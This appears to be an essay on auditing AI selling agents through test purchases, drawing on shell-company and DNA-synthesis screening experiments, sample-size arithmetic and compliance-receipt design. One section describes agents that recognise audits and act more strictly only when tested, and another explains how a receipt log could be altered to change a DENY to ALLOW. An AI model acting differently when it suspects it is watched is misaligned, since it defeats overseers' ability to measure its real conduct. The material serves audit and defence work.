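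The largest such experiment tested firms that sell shell companies, which have no business of their own and can hide their owners. International rules require these firms to collect proof of a customer's identity. To see whether they complied, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 firms in 182 countries in 2010 and 2011 for *Global Shell Games*.

The researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a company, gave ordinary reasons such as tax and liability, and asked what documents they would need. The baseline emails came from customers in eight low-risk countries, such as Norway and New Zealand. Other versions changed specific details. In one, the customer worked in government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption. In another, he was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities.

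The researchers assigned the versions to firms at random, so differences in the responses should be due to the emails and not to the kind of firm that received them. They wrote again if a firm had not replied within about a week. Two people coded every response separately, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. The main results outside the US-only sample were:

| Version of the email | Emails sent | No reply | Offered a company without any ID | Asked for certified ID |
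|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 1,118 | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Terrorism-financing risk | 425 | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Mentioned the international rules | 391 | 48.6% | 9.0% | 16.9% |
| Mentioned penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| Offered to pay extra for secrecy | 381 | 49.9% | 6.0% | 14.2% |

The remaining firms refused or asked for weaker identification. Across both samples, 22% of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and 48% did not ask for the certified documents that the researchers believed the rules required.

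Findley and colleagues also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to approach to get an offer of an untraceable company. It was about 25 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones, so firms were most careful in the places with the worst reputation. Reminding firms of the rules made little difference. But in the separate US sample, mentioning enforcement by the tax authorities cut the share of offers without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%.

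The researchers were especially troubled that firms asked the corruption-risk customer for certified documents less often than the low-risk one, but this was mostly because fewer firms replied to him. Among the firms that replied, about a third asked for certified documents in each case. This comparison is less reliable than the randomised one, because firms that reply to a suspicious email may differ from those that reply to an ordinary one. Still, the similar rates suggest that firms largely ignored the corruption risk rather than relaxing their checks because of it.

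A firm might ignore an email because the customer looked suspicious or because it ignored most emails. To find out which, the researchers sent a harmless question to firms that had never answered. About nine in ten ignored that too, so most of the silence was unrelated to how suspicious the customer looked.

The researchers never bought a company, so the experiment measured only what firms said they would require, and some might have asked for documents later. When the team repeated the study in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 enquiries, the share of offers without identification was 10%, up from 8.7% in the first round. This small rise may not be real, because the two rounds covered different sets of firms, but a decade of stricter rules had produced no visible improvement.

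### The 1918 influenza orders

In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) did complete their purchases. They placed orders with 38 suppliers for pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. Each piece was legal to sell. The customer used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and gave the office address of a non-profit that had no laboratory.

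Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped. Only one asked for evidence that the work was authorised, because it had detected a different hazard, the toxin ricin, in the same customer's orders. It shipped the influenza pieces without comment. Some weeks after law enforcement was due to speak with the suppliers, the researchers placed new orders with eight American firms outside the industry consortium. All eight shipped, and none verified the customer's identity or asked for authorisation.

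Several consortium members told the researchers that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because each piece was legal and harmless by itself. They could not see what the customer had bought elsewhere. Some added that if they demanded authorisation for legal orders, they would lose customers to less cautious competitors.

The consortium called the study misleading. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, it said that suppliers knew the orders were connected to prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. The consortium's account is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of an obscure customer at a desk-based non-profit. If the suppliers did know of the connection, the test shows less about how they would treat a customer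 they didn't know.

The count of 36 also combines two failures. Some suppliers may have missed the sequence, which better software could fix, while others may have recognised it and shipped anyway, which would require a change in policy or law. For most suppliers, the researchers could not tell which had happened. They also had no matched orders from a customer with an obvious research need, so the study could not measure how often suppliers wrongly refuse legitimate customers.

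### Tests since 2025

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, ran a similar test on a public identity check. It applied for subsidised health insurance for 20 fictitious people, and in September 2025 18 of them had coverage, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month in tax credits (Axios, *Obamacare exchanges vulnerable to fraud*, 2025). GAO cautions that the results are illustrative and do not generalise to all enrolments.

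Newer results for DNA suppliers are mostly secret. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* set out a project for 2024 and 2025 that would send orders from varied customers through suppliers' normal channels. The IFP essay reports that one unpublished study, which its authors worked on with EBRC, and two more whose evidence they reviewed all confirmed that screening is inadequate, but outsiders cannot check the numbers. The essay also offers a single anecdote, in which its authors received a short piece of the Ebola genome at a shared office in 2025 without being asked any questions. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds projects in this field.

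Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of agents that sell to other agents.

### Testing a selling agent

An auditor could adapt these methods to the fifty-cent scan as follows:

1. The auditor sets up several ordinary-looking websites, such as a guesthouse's, and consents in writing to scans of them. Even a scan that the seller should have refused then harms nobody.
2. Using the seller's own policy, the auditor writes down the correct response to each test order in advance.
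3. The auditor creates matched pairs of buying agents that send the same order from similar wallets. The honest one can publish the seller's code on the site. The dishonest one cannot, and offers an excuse.
4. The auditor randomly varies details that should not matter, such as the buyer's language, country and time of day. Some orders also include a real warning sign, such as a firm that claims to run two sites but wants a hundred scanned.
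5. The agents place their orders over several weeks. If the seller does not respond to one, the auditor follows up with a harmless request.
6. Two people who do not know which buyer was honest record whether the seller served, questioned or refused each one.

The auditor should report missed misuse as a share of dishonest buyers and false refusals as a share of honest ones. A single accuracy score can make a useless check look effective. If nine in ten test buyers were honest, an agent that served everyone would be 90% accurate. An agent that was offline throughout the test would miss no misuse, but it would also serve no honest buyers.

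Some dishonest buyers, such as a former contractor whose password still works, will pass even if the agent follows its policy perfectly. The auditor should include such buyers in the test but report their results separately, because stopping them requires a better policy, not closer compliance with the current one.

### How many tests are enough

If an agent wrongly serves a share *p* of dishonest buyers, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and 300 tests, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1%. Lower limits require many more tests:

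| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Price of that many scans |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | $29.50 |
| 1% | 299 | $149.50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $1,497.50 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $14,978 |

If a check passes every test, an auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly three divided by the number of tests, so 300 tests without a failure give an upper limit of about 1%. One failure in 300 tests raises that limit to about 1.6%, and three failures raise it to about 2.6%.

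Convincing test customers are harder to produce than scans. A search for unknown weaknesses would require real companies with credentials, so an auditor might manage only a few dozen purchases. The auditor could also run thousands of simulated orders on a copy of the agent. These would show how the agent handles many kinds of story, but not whether the live system is connected to the same checks.

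Measuring unfair treatment also takes large samples. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 5% of honest buyers who write in English and 10% of those who write in Portuguese. An auditor would need about 435 honest orders in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the orders the seller will face. Testing an agent with 300 copies of one excuse shows little about how it would respond to a new one. Even a correct estimate is only the failure rate per attempt. If that rate is 1%, an intruder who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the seller settles payments only when it accepts an order, the failed attempts cost the intruder almost nothing.

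A result also goes out of date when the seller changes its agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every claim about an agent's reliability should name the exact model, tools, permissions and controls it covers. A significant change to any of these would void the claim or require partial retesting. Under that rule, the security company could not keep advertising 300 clean tests after switching to a new model.

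### When the agent suspects a test

A dishonest seller could program its agent to be strict only with buyers that look like auditors. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years in a similar way, because their software recognised the test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. A language model might also treat apparent auditors more strictly without being told to, since some models can recognise artificial scenarios and behave more cautiously in them.

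A selling agent could recognize a test from a newly registered website with no visitors, a wallet without a history or a burst of similar orders. Findley and colleagues faced the same problem when testing people, so they routed their emails through other countries, added small language mistakes and waited at least three months before contacting a firm again. An auditor could use established websites whose owners have agreed to help, build up a history of ordinary purchases in its wallets and spread out its orders.

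The auditor can also measure how much recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour by randomly making some dishonest test orders look artificial and others natural. If the agent refuses 99% of the artificial ones but only 90% of the natural ones, it may be recognising tests, and 90% is the better estimate of how often it would refuse real dishonest customers. The agent may instead be reacting to suspicious details that real intruders would also show, so the auditor should choose signs of artificiality unrelated to misuse.

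### What an auditor may lawfully and fairly do

Test purchases involve deception. The shell-company researchers obtained ethics board approval and argued that they could not have learned the truth by asking. They estimated that each reply took a firm three to five minutes, and they destroyed the information that identified individual firms. They stopped before buying anything because signing legal documents under a false name would have been a crime. Edison and colleagues told law enforcement in advance and gave suppliers more than 90 days' private notice before publishing.

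An auditor of the security company should not order a scan of a stranger's website, which could be illegal and might expose a real weakness. The auditor also should not forge credentials or impersonate a real person. It can recruit real companies to place orders under their own names. For a scan, the auditor could cancel the order as soon as the agent agrees to start, or use a site with planted flaws.

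An auditor that tests a seller without permission may breach the seller's terms of service. A seller or marketplace can remove many of the legal difficulties by agreeing in advance to unannounced tests. Mackelprang wants consistent assurances from the FBI about what happens if a supplier reports a test order, to protect the testers and avoid wasting FBI agents' time. An auditor needs a similar arrangement with any body that might receive a seller's report. The auditor should also have the seller remove any red flags the test orders created, so that they do not count against the companies that helped with the test.

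### What the records should contain

Test purchases cover a small sample of invented orders, so the auditor also needs records of real ones. Each record should include what the agent asked, what the buyer showed, what the agent decided and why, and which versions of the policy and model the agent used. The retention limits for each tier still apply.

The auditor can partly solve the main weakness of a records audit by checking the seller's log against its own purchases. It knows exactly what its buying agents said and received, so if the log omits or misdescribes one of those orders, the rest of the log is suspect too.

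#### Compliance receipts

A standard receipt would make such records easier to compare. Hopley (2026), in *Categorical Compliance Screening Receipt Format for Agentic-Payment Flows*, proposes one for companies that screen x402 payments. It is only a draft, which one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and its stated expiry date was 27 November 2026. It would work like this:

1. The screening company checks the payer and chooses one of three results: ALLOW, REFER (which calls for a closer look and perhaps a report to the authorities) or DENY.
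2. It creates a receipt with the result, the time, its own identifier, the legal jurisdictions whose rules it applied, and the version of the formatting rules. A hash stands in for the payer's identity.
3. It calculates a hash of the whole receipt and stores it with the receipt's position in the log and the hash of the previous receipt.
4. An auditor later recalculates the hashes and confirms that they match and that no position is missing.

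The receipt does not record what the agent asked, what the buyer showed or the reason for the decision. The security company would have to keep those details in a separate record linked to the receipt.

The log is also easier to alter than the draft suggests. Each receipt's hash leaves out the link to the previous receipt, so a company could change an old DENY to ALLOW, recalculate that receipt's hash, copy it into the next entry and leave the rest of the log untouched. It could also delete the most recent receipts without breaking the chain. For companies with long retention duties, the draft recommends storage that prevents changes, but does not require it.

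Signing is also optional and covers only the bundles of receipts that a company gives to an auditor. The company and the auditor would use the same secret key, so the auditor could not prove to anyone else which of them had created a bundle.

A stronger design would include the previous entry's hash in each new log entry, so that altering an old entry would change every later hash. The seller would sign each receipt with its private key and give the buyer a copy. It would also send the latest hash to an outside body every day, which would expose later changes to anything already in the log. An auditor's buying agents could then check whether their receipts appear in the seller's records. A receipt would prove only what the seller recorded, so the auditor would still need test purchases to find out whether the check took place.

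### Who audits, who pays and what happens next

Hsu and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence for an agent's reliability: a description based on the institution's own documents, tests run by the institution, and the same tests run by a qualified independent assessor. A small seller could reasonably use its own tests for a basic scan, but a verified service should have an independent audit.

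An auditor that a seller chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. A marketplace could reduce this problem by charging every seller a small fee, assigning auditors at random and paying them the same whatever they find. But the marketplace earns money from sales, so it also has a reason to prefer lenient audits, and someone else should occasionally repeat its auditors' tests. On the open web, no one can collect the fee. The IFP essay argues that governments should eventually back audits of DNA suppliers, and that non-profit groups can develop the methods first. Other services that could cause serious harm may need the same arrangement.

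Publishing the results helps honest customers and puts pressure on careless sellers, but a list of failures would show intruders which sellers to use. IFP warns that even a list of suppliers that do screen would show intruders which ones to avoid. This risk matters less for cheap scans, since intruders can try many sellers anyway. An auditor could publish the number of tests, both error rates, the date and the agent's version, and give the details of each failure only to the seller. If it found a serious flaw, it could withhold the seller's result until the seller fixed it or a deadline, such as 90 days, passed.

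After a failure, the seller should find the cause, search its records for real orders that got through the same way, and pass a new set of tests. The new tests should use different stories, since an agent may have learned to refuse only the old ones. Retesting can confirm that a fix worked. In 2025, researchers found that AI-designed proteins could evade some DNA-screening tools. They then helped develop a patch that flagged 97% of the malicious sequences in a second test.

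The consequences of a failure should depend on the service. One wrongly delivered basic scan in 300 might call for a correction, while one wrongly delivered weakness search could justify suspending that service until the seller passes again. Automatic fines for every failure would give sellers a strong reason to focus on spotting auditors rather than intruders. A marketplace could reserve its heaviest penalties for sellers that hide failures, falsify records or repeatedly fail to fix the same problem.
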